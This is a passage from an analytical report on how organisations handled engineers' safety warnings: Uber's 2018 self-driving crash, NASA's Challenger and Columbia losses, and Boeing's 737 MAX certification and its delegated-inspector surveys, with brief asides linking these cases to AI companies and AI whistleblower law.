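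Wired reports that Miller asked Uber to put a second operator back in every car and to cut the fleet dramatically. He also wanted the group to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety" (Fortune, 2018). According to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*, he complained that nobody had properly investigated a series of near misses.

Miller wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). That would mean about 14 cases in a month, while the records Uber gave investigators average about two a month. However, those records cover only cars in autonomous mode, and Miller may also have been counting damage that happened under manual driving.

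Uber kept testing with one operator. Futurism's *Warning Signs* says that the executives appear to have ignored the email, but no reply or internal discussion is public. Miller sent it on a Tuesday and the crash happened on Sunday night, so the executives had three full working days to act, which is too short a time to treat their inaction as a refusal. By contrast, the OpenAI executives who received a warning by email in 2026 answered it and cited the release schedule. Miller left Uber the month of the crash, and there is no public evidence that the company punished him.

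The clearer case of managers overruling a concern came in autumn 2017, when Uber removed the second operator despite employees' objections. Barentine told Wired that all his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about the change, but it is unclear how many told the people responsible for it.

### Whether Miller's requests would have prevented the crash

A second operator would probably have made the crash less likely. Under the old arrangement, that person spent much of the time on a laptop and might not have noticed Herzberg either. But Vasquez would have been much less likely to stream a television show for 40 minutes beside a colleague, especially when managers encouraged operators to report one another. Caplinger and Flavio Beltran, whom Uber also fired over a photo, told Wired they would never have taken their pictures with someone else in the car. They have an obvious interest in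 saying so, but the NTSB also thought a second operator would have helped watch the road and reminded the driver of the job.

Uber could have put two operators in each car within days by pairing existing staff and running fewer shifts. It had 254 operators and 40 cars in Tempe, and Vasquez had begun her own training in the second seat. The change would have cut the miles driven roughly in half, a painful choice a few weeks before the chief executive's visit, and few companies reverse a policy that fast because of one email from a manager in another division. Uber had a much better opportunity in the five months after employees first objected.

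Cutting the fleet would have reduced the risk less directly. Taking three-quarters of the cars off the road would have cut the chance that one met Herzberg that night by about three-quarters, but any car that did would have had the same faulty software. Volvo's braking system, which had been disabled, might have saved her even with a distracted operator. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the company assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

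### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, began its own review and commissioned an outside one. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It left Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed its software to account for jaywalkers. A new camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

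The company also introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee in the group report an issue and request a suspension of testing. This would have done little to help Miller, who had already reached the head of the group. He needed someone to report to who had the authority to stop testing and no mileage target to meet. Uber's new safety department, which it made independent of the development and testing teams, comes closer to providing such a person. The NTSB thought organisational changes like this might bring the most lasting benefit, but Uber expected its full safety management system to take four to five years.

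Khosrowshahi told staff in November 2018 that "we have screwed up", though he also disparaged the press coverage, according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. At the same meeting, Meyhofer defended the group's culture by citing a survey score of 83% for trust. A source told the reporters that the 83% measured how employees felt about the company's commitment to safety, which would have answered the criticism better. Some insiders later told Business Insider that the underlying problems remained, and that some employees believed their conference rooms were bugged even after Uber had confirmed they were not. Employees who suspect this are unlikely to trust a new reporting channel.

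### Who was held responsible

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Sullivan Polk, cleared Uber of criminal liability (Meyer, 2019). Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, according to Techyes' *Uber self driving crash fatal arizona update*. A technical program manager had phoned the Tempe detective to warn that Vasquez might take too much of the blame, and that Uber had ignored risks in its rush to get cars on the road. Wired found little sign that the call had any effect. NTSB investigations do not determine liability, so the agency's findings did not settle the legal question.

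Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days, and later with other relatives. The daughter put the first settlement in the low millions of dollars. The delay to Uber's programme was a far bigger loss. The group went nine months without testing on public roads, and its target for a driverless taxi slipped from 2018 to 2022. A second operator in each of the 40 Tempe cars, paid the top wage of $24 an hour, would have cost about $8.4 million a year even if the cars had run day and night, and the programme was spending hundreds of millions.

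## NASA's Challenger and Columbia losses

In January 1986, managers at NASA and one of its contractors spent an evening arguing with engineers who wanted to stop the next day's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle took off the following morning and broke up after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board. Many of those involved in the argument later described it to investigators or under oath. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published that June, is among the most detailed public records of managers overruling a safety concern.

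### Why the cold mattered

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. At each joint between segments, a pair of rubber O-rings, each about 7 mm thick, had to keep the burning gas inside, with the second ring as a backup for the first. When the booster ignited, the pressure bent the joint and widened the gap by up to 0.7 mm in about six-tenths of a second. The compressed rubber had to spring back quickly enough to fill the gap, while gas pressure pushed it into place.

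Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold, and the Rogers Commission found that an O-ring at 75°F (24°C) was five times as responsive as one at 30°F (−1°C). Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had tested this in 1985 by pulling metal away from an O-ring about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. A launch at 50°F could still succeed because the gas normally helped to press the ring into the gap, but the slower rubber left much less margin for other problems.

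On the morning of Challenger's launch, the coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28°F. Smoke came out of the joint within a second of ignition, and a flame appeared after 58 seconds and burned towards the main fuel tank. The Rogers Commission blamed a faulty design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that forecasters expected a very cold night in Florida. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, arranged a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. He told his colleagues in Utah that engineers should make this decision, not programme managers.

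The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who specialised in the seals, explained that the worst leak past an O-ring in these joints had happened on the coldest flight so far, in January 1985, when the joints were at 53°F. The grease behind the ring had turned black. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then gave the company's advice not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

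NASA managers objected to Thiokol's recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Someone pointed out that soot had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked far more, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Witnesses remembered him asking whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he might have used some of those words, but only to point out that a 53°F limit could delay the launch that long.

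The objection to the rule had merit, because a permanent minimum of 53°F could have stopped launches on many winter mornings. Earlier that day, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, which would have disrupted NASA's schedule very little. By turning a worry about one launch into a general limit, the engineers made their concern much harder for NASA to accept.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers on a pad, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers agreed to recommend the launch.

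They reasoned that an O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that if the first ring failed, the second would seal the joint. The second argument was weak because NASA had officially stopped relying on the backup ring in 1982, after tests showed that it might stop sealing as the joint bent.

At about 11 p.m. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had done all he could, and that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide. William Lucas, Marshall's director, and Hardy both said later that they would have objected if they had known how many of Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch.

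McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers in Florida. He said he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the shuttle fly in conditions the boosters weren't qualified for. They replied that this was not his concern. Late that night Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, called Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme, and told him that rough seas might make it hard to recover the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. The launch director and the head of space flight at NASA headquarters did not hear about the dispute either. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

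### The evidence the engineers could have shown

The engineers could have made a stronger argument against launching in the cold. On the night before the Challenger launch, the managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. Including the flights without damage would have made the pattern obvious. The Rogers Commission found damage to the joints between booster segments on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty launched at 66°F or above.

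In early 1984, NASA increased the air pressure it used to test these joints for leaks, and the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. This complicates the link between cold and damage, because all four cold flights came after the change. But all four had damage, compared with only two of the eleven warmer flights after the change. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of these fifteen flights would all be among the six damaged ones would be about 1 in 90.

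That calculation would have given Boisjoly a number when NASA asked for one, but it would not have predicted a disaster, since all those flights had landed safely and none had been nearly as cold.

He may also have been wrong to think he needed a number. A contractor normally had to show its hardware was ready to fly. Lund testified that on this occasion "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he did not notice the reversal until days later. The next morning, Rockwell, which had built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch because of ice on the launch pad, but NASA's managers did not take this as advice to stop. The ice played no part in the accident. The Commission thought Rockwell had been ambiguous, but also that NASA seemed to want proof that launching was unsafe.

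### The flight schedule and Thiokol's contract

In 1985 NASA published a plan to reach 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985 and had scheduled 15 for 1986, more than the Rogers Commission thought it could achieve. Some contract staff at the launch site were working 72 hours a week. Spare parts were so scarce that technicians had taken 45 of the parts Challenger needed from other orbiters.

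The pace of launches also meant that some evidence arrived too late for NASA's main readiness review for Challenger, which took place while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. That flight had launched at 58°F, and an O-ring in one of its boosters had eroded in the same kind of joint that later failed on Challenger. Inspectors didn't finish examining the boosters until four days after the review.

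The schedule pressure on the Challenger launch came from the shuttle programme's own commitments to its customers and its promise to make spaceflight routine. No evidence supported rumours that the White House had wanted the launch to coincide with the president's State of the Union address, and everyone with a key role in the decision swore that nobody outside NASA had pressed them to launch.

Thiokol was also worried about losing business. Its booster contract was worth an estimated $800 million when NASA awarded it. In a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly warned that if Thiokol did not fix the seals in time, NASA might give the work to a competitor or a flight might fail. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". Mason disagreed, saying that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him and had probably affected the engineers more.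 The contract that Boisjoly had used as a reason to fix the joint also gave Thiokol a reason to agree with NASA on the night before the launch.

### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

McDonald told the Commission about the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center. He and Boisjoly then testified in detail about how their company, Thiokol, had reversed its advice. At a hearing of the House Committee on Science and Technology that June, Thiokol said it was proud of the employees who had testified, naming both men, and praised their candour.

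In the spring after the Challenger accident, Thiokol took away much of McDonald's responsibility and kept Boisjoly away from NASA, until the Commission's chairman, William Rogers, publicly objected that men like these deserved promotion. After members of Congress threatened the company's contracts, Thiokol put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, and he stayed with the company for years. Boisjoly went on sick leave that summer and never returned to his old work. He said colleagues had shunned him. He sued Thiokol without success, later lectured on engineering ethics, and received an award for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988.

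Thiokol is not known to have punished Allan McDonald or Roger Boisjoly for opposing the Challenger launch. Their trouble with the company began when they told outsiders about their opposition. McDonald recovered his position because people with power over Thiokol's income noticed what had happened to him. Few whistleblowers have a presidential commission paying attention to how their employer treats them.

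### Did the managers know what they were risking?

According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that the managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. People who study the accident still disagree about which of these two accusations is right.

The managers may have known the launch was dangerous and gone ahead to protect the schedule and the contract. If so, they would probably have talked about dates, pressured anyone who objected, and kept the dispute from people who might stop them. Mulloy's remark about April, Mason's remark about hats and the call to Aldrich that left out the O-rings are evidence of all three behaviors.

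In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. A group comes to accept a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes the culture she blamed as one of "production pressures, allegiance to hierarchy, and rule-following". In her account, the managers did not think they were breaking a rule. The files from before 1986 mostly support her account, with people recording the damage openly, finding a technical reason to accept it and approving the next flight by the usual procedure.

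| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded an O-ring in flight for the first time, to a depth of 0.053 inches | Kept flying, and did not log it as a problem |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not work once the joint bent | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Accepted it, because they expected at most 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
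| January 1985 | Soot had passed the first ring at 53°F, and heat had reached the second | Called it "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| June 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring had never sealed and the second had eroded | Imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The original design allowed for no O-ring erosion. By 1984, managers were relying on a margin of about 5% between the worst erosion they expected and the worst they had tested.

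Thiokol's engineers had themselves taken part in accepting the seal problem. Boisjoly's main chart on 27 January came unchanged from an August 1985 briefing at NASA headquarters, which had described the seals as a critical problem but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Marshall wanted old problems off its list, and in December Brian Russell, one of the engineers trying to fix the seals, asked for the problem to be formally closed even though they had not fixed it. McDonald passed the request on to NASA. Russell later told the Commission that he had made it "because I was asked to do it."

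Vaughan's explanation also better answers an obvious objection to the first one, that a disaster was the worst thing that could happen to the schedule. The shuttle did not fly again for more than two and a half years after the accident. A manager who thought Challenger was likely to blow up would surely have waited a day. But a manager could still have been at fault if he suspected that the risk was higher than usual and preferred not to examine it closely.

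By late 1985 some of the engineers did not regard the damage as normal. In a second memo that July, Boisjoly warned Lund that a failure could cost lives. Bob Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began an October report with the word "HELP!" and came to think that the company should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the seals. Asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

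The teleconference is the hardest part of the story for Vaughan to explain, because her account implies that the managers behaved that night as they always had. Hardy testified that the discussion was much like those before many other flights, but Lund said he had never heard such things from the people at Marshall. If Lund was right, NASA abandoned its usual burden of proof just when that standard would have stopped a launch. A defender of Vaughan could answer that Marshall was always hard on weak data, and that Thiokol's data looked weak.

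Normalisation explains very well why NASA was still flying with a bad joint after more than four years of warnings. It is less convincing as an explanation of what Thiokol's managers did during their half hour off the line. By then the company's own experts had told them that the cold made this launch different from the others, and Mason responded by asking Lund to stop thinking like an engineer. The managers probably did believe that the shuttle would survive, but the displeasure of NASA, their customer, made that easier to believe.

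The disagreement affects how to prevent a repeat. Threatening to punish managers may deter those who know they are taking a dangerous risk, but it does little about those who sincerely think the damage is normal. They need someone who has not spent years getting used to the damage to ask why there is any at all.

### Columbia's deadline

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle returned to the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

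NASA's design rules did not allow foam to come off and hit the orbiter, but it had happened on many flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers had come to see it as a repair job between flights instead of a danger to the crew. In October 2002 a large piece struck one of the boosters. Classifying this as an anomaly would have required managers to resolve it before flying again, and they decided not to. They set a deadline for an explanation, but it fell after Columbia's launch.

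NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a connecting section of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004 to show the White House and Congress that it could keep the station on schedule. This required ten shuttle missions in less than sixteen months. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date in days, hours, minutes and seconds, similar to the countdown clock Boeing later used on its 737 MAX programme. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the deadline as an "artificial requirement" that had produced intense schedule pressure.

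The foam case fits Vaughan's theory closely, but the board's agreement with her is not independent support because, according to NASA's history, she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents. One email fits the theory less well. During the flight, Linda Ham, who led the team managing the mission, wrote that the reasons for continuing to fly after the October foam strike had been "lousy". She evidently saw that the argument was weak, but she seems to have been worried about whether this would delay the next launch, not about the crew already in orbit.

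### The requests for images and the unsent email

Engineers studying film of the launch noticed the strike the next morning, according to the board's account in Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. The film did not show how badly the strike had damaged the wing. Pictures from military satellites or telescopes might have shown this, and engineers made three separate attempts to get them.

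Ham ended the effort to get images on 22 January. She had looked for a manager with a formal requirement for them and found none, but she did not ask the team assessing the damage. The day before, she had said at a meeting that there was not much anyone could do about it during the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, might have been possible, though risky, if NASA had discovered the damage early enough. The February deadline is less closely linked to this refusal than to the decision to keep flying after October. Ham may simply have shared NASA's long-held belief that foam strikes did not endanger the shuttle.

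Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the damage team, had already emailed a manager to ask whether the agency could "petition (beg)" for outside help. When he learned there would be no pictures, he wrote a much stronger email. He called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", said the damage could present grave hazards, and mentioned the posters all over NASA that read, "If it's not safe, say so." He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators he had not wanted to go over his managers' heads.

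Rocha had asked for the images in writing, and his managers knew it, but he held back his judgement that refusing them might be disastrous. It took no threat to stop him from saying so. One request had already failed, so he had little reason to expect a blunter one to succeed, and sending it would have meant openly defying the people he worked for.

Thiokol's engineers told their managers directly not to launch Challenger, and the managers overruled them. A rule that an engineer's objection must reach the launch director could have saved the shuttle. The same rule would not have helped Columbia, because Rocha never sent his email. Someone would have had to ask the damage team what it was worried about, which Ham could have done with a phone call.

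## Boeing's 737 MAX and the years since

Some of Boeing's engineers check aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and can refuse to approve them. The engineers at Thiokol and NASA lacked that authority. That authority did not prevent two crashes of Boeing's new 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest public account of what happened inside Boeing. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the staff collected about 600,000 pages of records and quoted many of Boeing's internal emails, which are better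 evidence than the committee's opinion of them.

### An old aircraft and a new rival

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to use up to 15% less fuel. Boeing could respond by designing a new aircraft or by putting new engines on the 737, which dated from the 1960s. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told staff that he didn't expect the company to put new engines on the 737. He thought a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade was probably the right answer.

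American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. That spring its chief executive reportedly phoned Boeing's chief executive to say that he was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. It also promised to buy 100 updated 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing approved the update in August, seven months after Albaugh's talk. One industry analyst estimated that the update would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for an all-new design.

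The 737 MAX updated an old design, which can be a safe choice because airlines and pilots already know the design's faults. Its new engines were larger and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can cause a stall, where the wings stop producing enough lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down.

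Boeing also told airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. In a December 2011 contract, it agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. By 2017, Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

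The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the Southwest discount would have cost it about 7 or 8% of its profit on those aircraft, which it could have afforded. The promise was probably worth more as a selling point, because an airline that has to retrain its pilots anyway has less reason to stay with Boeing instead of switching to Airbus. In 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, who did not have enough simulators.

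Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". Any feature that pilots might need to practise using therefore threatened that objective, even if it made the aircraft safer.

### How MCAS worked and what Boeing told people about it

A sensor on each side of the aircraft's nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. When the measured angle was too high, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on only one of the two sensors. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do it again after the pilots had corrected it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed in Indonesia, and four times in about six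 minutes on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". This is unusually direct evidence that the training promise affected how Boeing described a safety-related system to others.

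In March 2016 Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request.

That August, the FAA provisionally approved training without a simulator and estimated that pilots could complete it on a computer in about two hours. A month later, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their part in the approval. In 2017, the chief technical pilot talked a foreign airline out of simulator training and told a colleague that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

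It is less clear how much simulator training would have helped. MCAS had malfunctioned in the same way on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. That crew landed safely because a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to cut power to the stabiliser, so practice with this failure might have saved the next flight. A simulator session that left out MCAS would have helped much less. The Ethiopian crew, however, crashed even though they had correctly identified the problem.

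Boeing had known since 2012 that pilots might struggle with MCAS. In a simulator that November, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. A design that did not require such a fast reaction would have been safer than any amount of training. After the crashes, Boeing made MCAS use both sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it also recommended simulator training.

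### Warnings during the design

Several engineers noticed these weaknesses before the MAX carried passengers. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer who also acted for the FAA raised concerns about false sensor readings, but his colleagues, especially the test pilots, discounted his concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

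None of these replies, as the House committee quotes them, mentions a deadline or the training promise. The engineers seem to have disagreed about how well pilots would cope. This is also not a good example of Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, because MCAS was new, so nobody had spent years watching it fail harmlessly.

Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, though he did not supervise any of them. The engineers had raised concerns, but Teal, unlike Thiokol's managers, had not heard them.

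Everyone on the programme knew about the schedule, though. Senior managers reviewed technical decisions in a conference room where Leverkuhn had clocks put in, counting down to the MAX's first power-up and first flight. He called them "an excitement generator" but acknowledged that they also reminded people of the schedule. In 2012 Boeing had also cut 2,000 hours from its planned retesting of the aircraft's electronics after changes. It is unknown whether those hours would have exposed the problems with MCAS.

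The link to cost and training is clearer with synthetic airspeed, a backup system that estimates an aircraft's speed from other data if the usual sensors fail. Boeing's 787 already had it. In February 2013 a technical pilot warned that making it standard on the MAX would probably jeopardise the programme's instruction to avoid simulator training.

After the crashes, Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had wanted the system, filed an internal complaint in which he wrote that fear of retaliation was high "despite all official assurances". By his account, Boeing's managers had rejected the system three times because of cost and training. He later told a Senate committee that his manager had argued against it in 2015 by saying, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Leverkuhn said he had not heard of the proposal until newspapers reported it, and that Boeing sometimes rejected changes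 because of schedule or cost, or because the aircraft did not need them.

Ewbank was describing events from years earlier, but the technical pilot's email supports his explanation and was written before anyone had died in a MAX. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that managers overruled a safety proposal for commercial reasons, but much weaker evidence that this explains the crashes. The House committee thought synthetic airspeed might have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor had failed, but the system would not have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down.

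### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, that assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, to say that workers were exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading some to bypass established procedures. Thirty-eight unfinished aircraft were parked outside. Pierson recommended stopping the production line until staff could catch up, and wrote that for the first time in his life he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft.

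Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first and the schedule second. He and Pierson did not meet until five weeks later. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept the line running and raised production from 47 aircraft a month to 52.

At that rate the factory built about twelve aircraft a week. If Moody's estimate was right, each week of a shutdown would have delayed $144 million to $180 million in profit. Boeing would have recovered much of this when it delivered the aircraft, but the delay would also have hurt airlines and suppliers. When workers suggested a pause that summer, their managers told them it was impossible because of the effect on suppliers, customers and the share price, according to a Seattle Times report that the House committee cites.

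Pierson retired in August 2018, several years before he had planned to, because he thought managers were not taking the problems seriously enough. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and one of the company's lawyers spoke to him. In February 2019, less than three weeks before the second crash, he wrote to every member of the board. He says none of them replied.

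Muilenburg told Congress that Pierson had raised "some good concerns", that Boeing had added quality checks in response, and that it had told him which issues it thought it had already dealt with. Pierson denies receiving that information. Muilenburg also acknowledged that Boeing had not reduced the production rate. Managers therefore heard Pierson's main request and rejected it, but nothing in Pierson's account suggests they punished him for asking. The committee found no evidence that the factory problems he described contributed to either crash.

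### Company employees who act for the regulator

The FAA relies on aircraft manufacturers to do part of its certification work, an arrangement called delegated certification. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, the FAA allows Boeing to run a unit of Boeing employees who decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether designs and finished aircraft meet the rules. Unit members often understand the aircraft better than a government inspector could, but Boeing pays their salaries and wants their approval.

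In aviation, undue pressure is pressure that interferes with the independent judgement of a person certifying safety. The FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million against Boeing over its South Carolina plant. It alleged that managers had harassed members of an inspection unit to make them inspect aircraft faster, threatened to replace them, and pressed them to inspect an aircraft that was not ready. According to Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing also allegedly refused to interview a well-qualified manager in the unit for a promotion after the manager reported undue pressure. If so, this was retaliation as well as pressure. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure at the plant.

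Boeing had already surveyed its unit members about the problem in November 2016, while they were certifying the MAX. More than 520 responded, and a whistleblower later gave the survey to the House committee. Of the respondents, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Of those who perceived undue pressure, 80% had encountered it more than once. In comments on the causes, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedule pressure, and the confusion of working for Boeing as an expert while also representing the FAA.

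The 39% is about 200 people. The unit had about 1,400 members in 2021. If it was the same size in 2016, at least 14% of its members felt pressure, even if nobody who skipped the survey did. The survey measured perceived pressure, not how many people had approved something they shouldn't have. Muilenburg pointed out that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. This is a reasonable defence of Boeing's training, but people who know how to file a report can still be afraid to do it.

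Some unit members also failed to pass on important information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances on the MAX programme in which members did not represent the FAA's interests. The engineer who raised concerns about false sensor readings in 2016 did not report those concerns to the FAA. Another member knew that a warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, but did not tell the FAA. Not all of this conduct broke the rules, and the committee did not establish the members' reasons. They may have feared the consequences, or thought their colleagues had settled the matter.

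Telling the FAA might not have been enough. In a draft internal survey from February 2020, 49% of the FAA safety staff who responded believed safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report them.

### The 2020 law and the surveys that followed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which prohibits supervisors at makers of large passenger aircraft from interfering with a unit member's work for the FAA. Individual supervisors who do so can face civil penalties. Interference includes harassment, threats, and giving members duties that conflict with their certification work. Companies also may not stop unit members from talking to the FAA directly.

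This provision goes further than an ordinary ban on retaliation, because a supervisor can break the law before the engineer has reported anything. Whistleblower laws, including those for AI workers, mostly deal with punishment after a report. The provision would not have protected Pierson, a factory manager who was not a member of the unit.

Surveys taken before and after the law give only a rough idea of whether it has worked.

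| Survey | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2016 | More than 520 unit members | 39% perceived undue pressure; 29% feared consequences for reporting it |
| Boeing, 2019 | Unit members | 44% reported undue pressure; 37% were concerned about retaliation |
| FAA, 2021 | 32 of about 1,400 unit members | 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence |
| Boeing, 2022 | Unit members | 49% said interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse |

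The 2021 result worried the FAA enough to open a new review, Levin reports in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. But the 35% represented only 11 people, according to Aviacionaldia (2021). Even if the FAA chose its 32 interviewees at random, the true share could have been between about 20% and 52%.

The Spokesman-Review reports that Boeing presented the 2022 survey as an improvement on 2019. Things probably had improved, since far more people thought they had got better than worse. However, a question about change does not show how many engineers were still under pressure. If 44% felt it in 2019 and the problem then eased for half of them, more than a fifth of the unit would still have been under pressure.

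Boeing told Aviation Week that it was working on about 20 improvements to the unit, and acknowledged that it had not done enough to tell members what happened after someone raised a concern. Telling them takes little effort and could help a lot. It raises p in the decision rule, which is how likely people think it is that speaking up will change something.

### The expert panel, the door plug and the 2025 penalty

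The 2020 law also required an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The expert panel examined more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews. Its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It described a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture.

Boeing had reorganised the management of its certification unit by then. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions about salaries and furloughs, according to The Air Current. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them different assignments they hadn't asked for. This is better evidence than the 2021 survey because the panel spoke to far more people and could compare their accounts with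 documents. The law is hard to enforce against retaliation as subtle as a slightly smaller pay rise. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up, but that "there is more work to do", Fortune (2024) reports.

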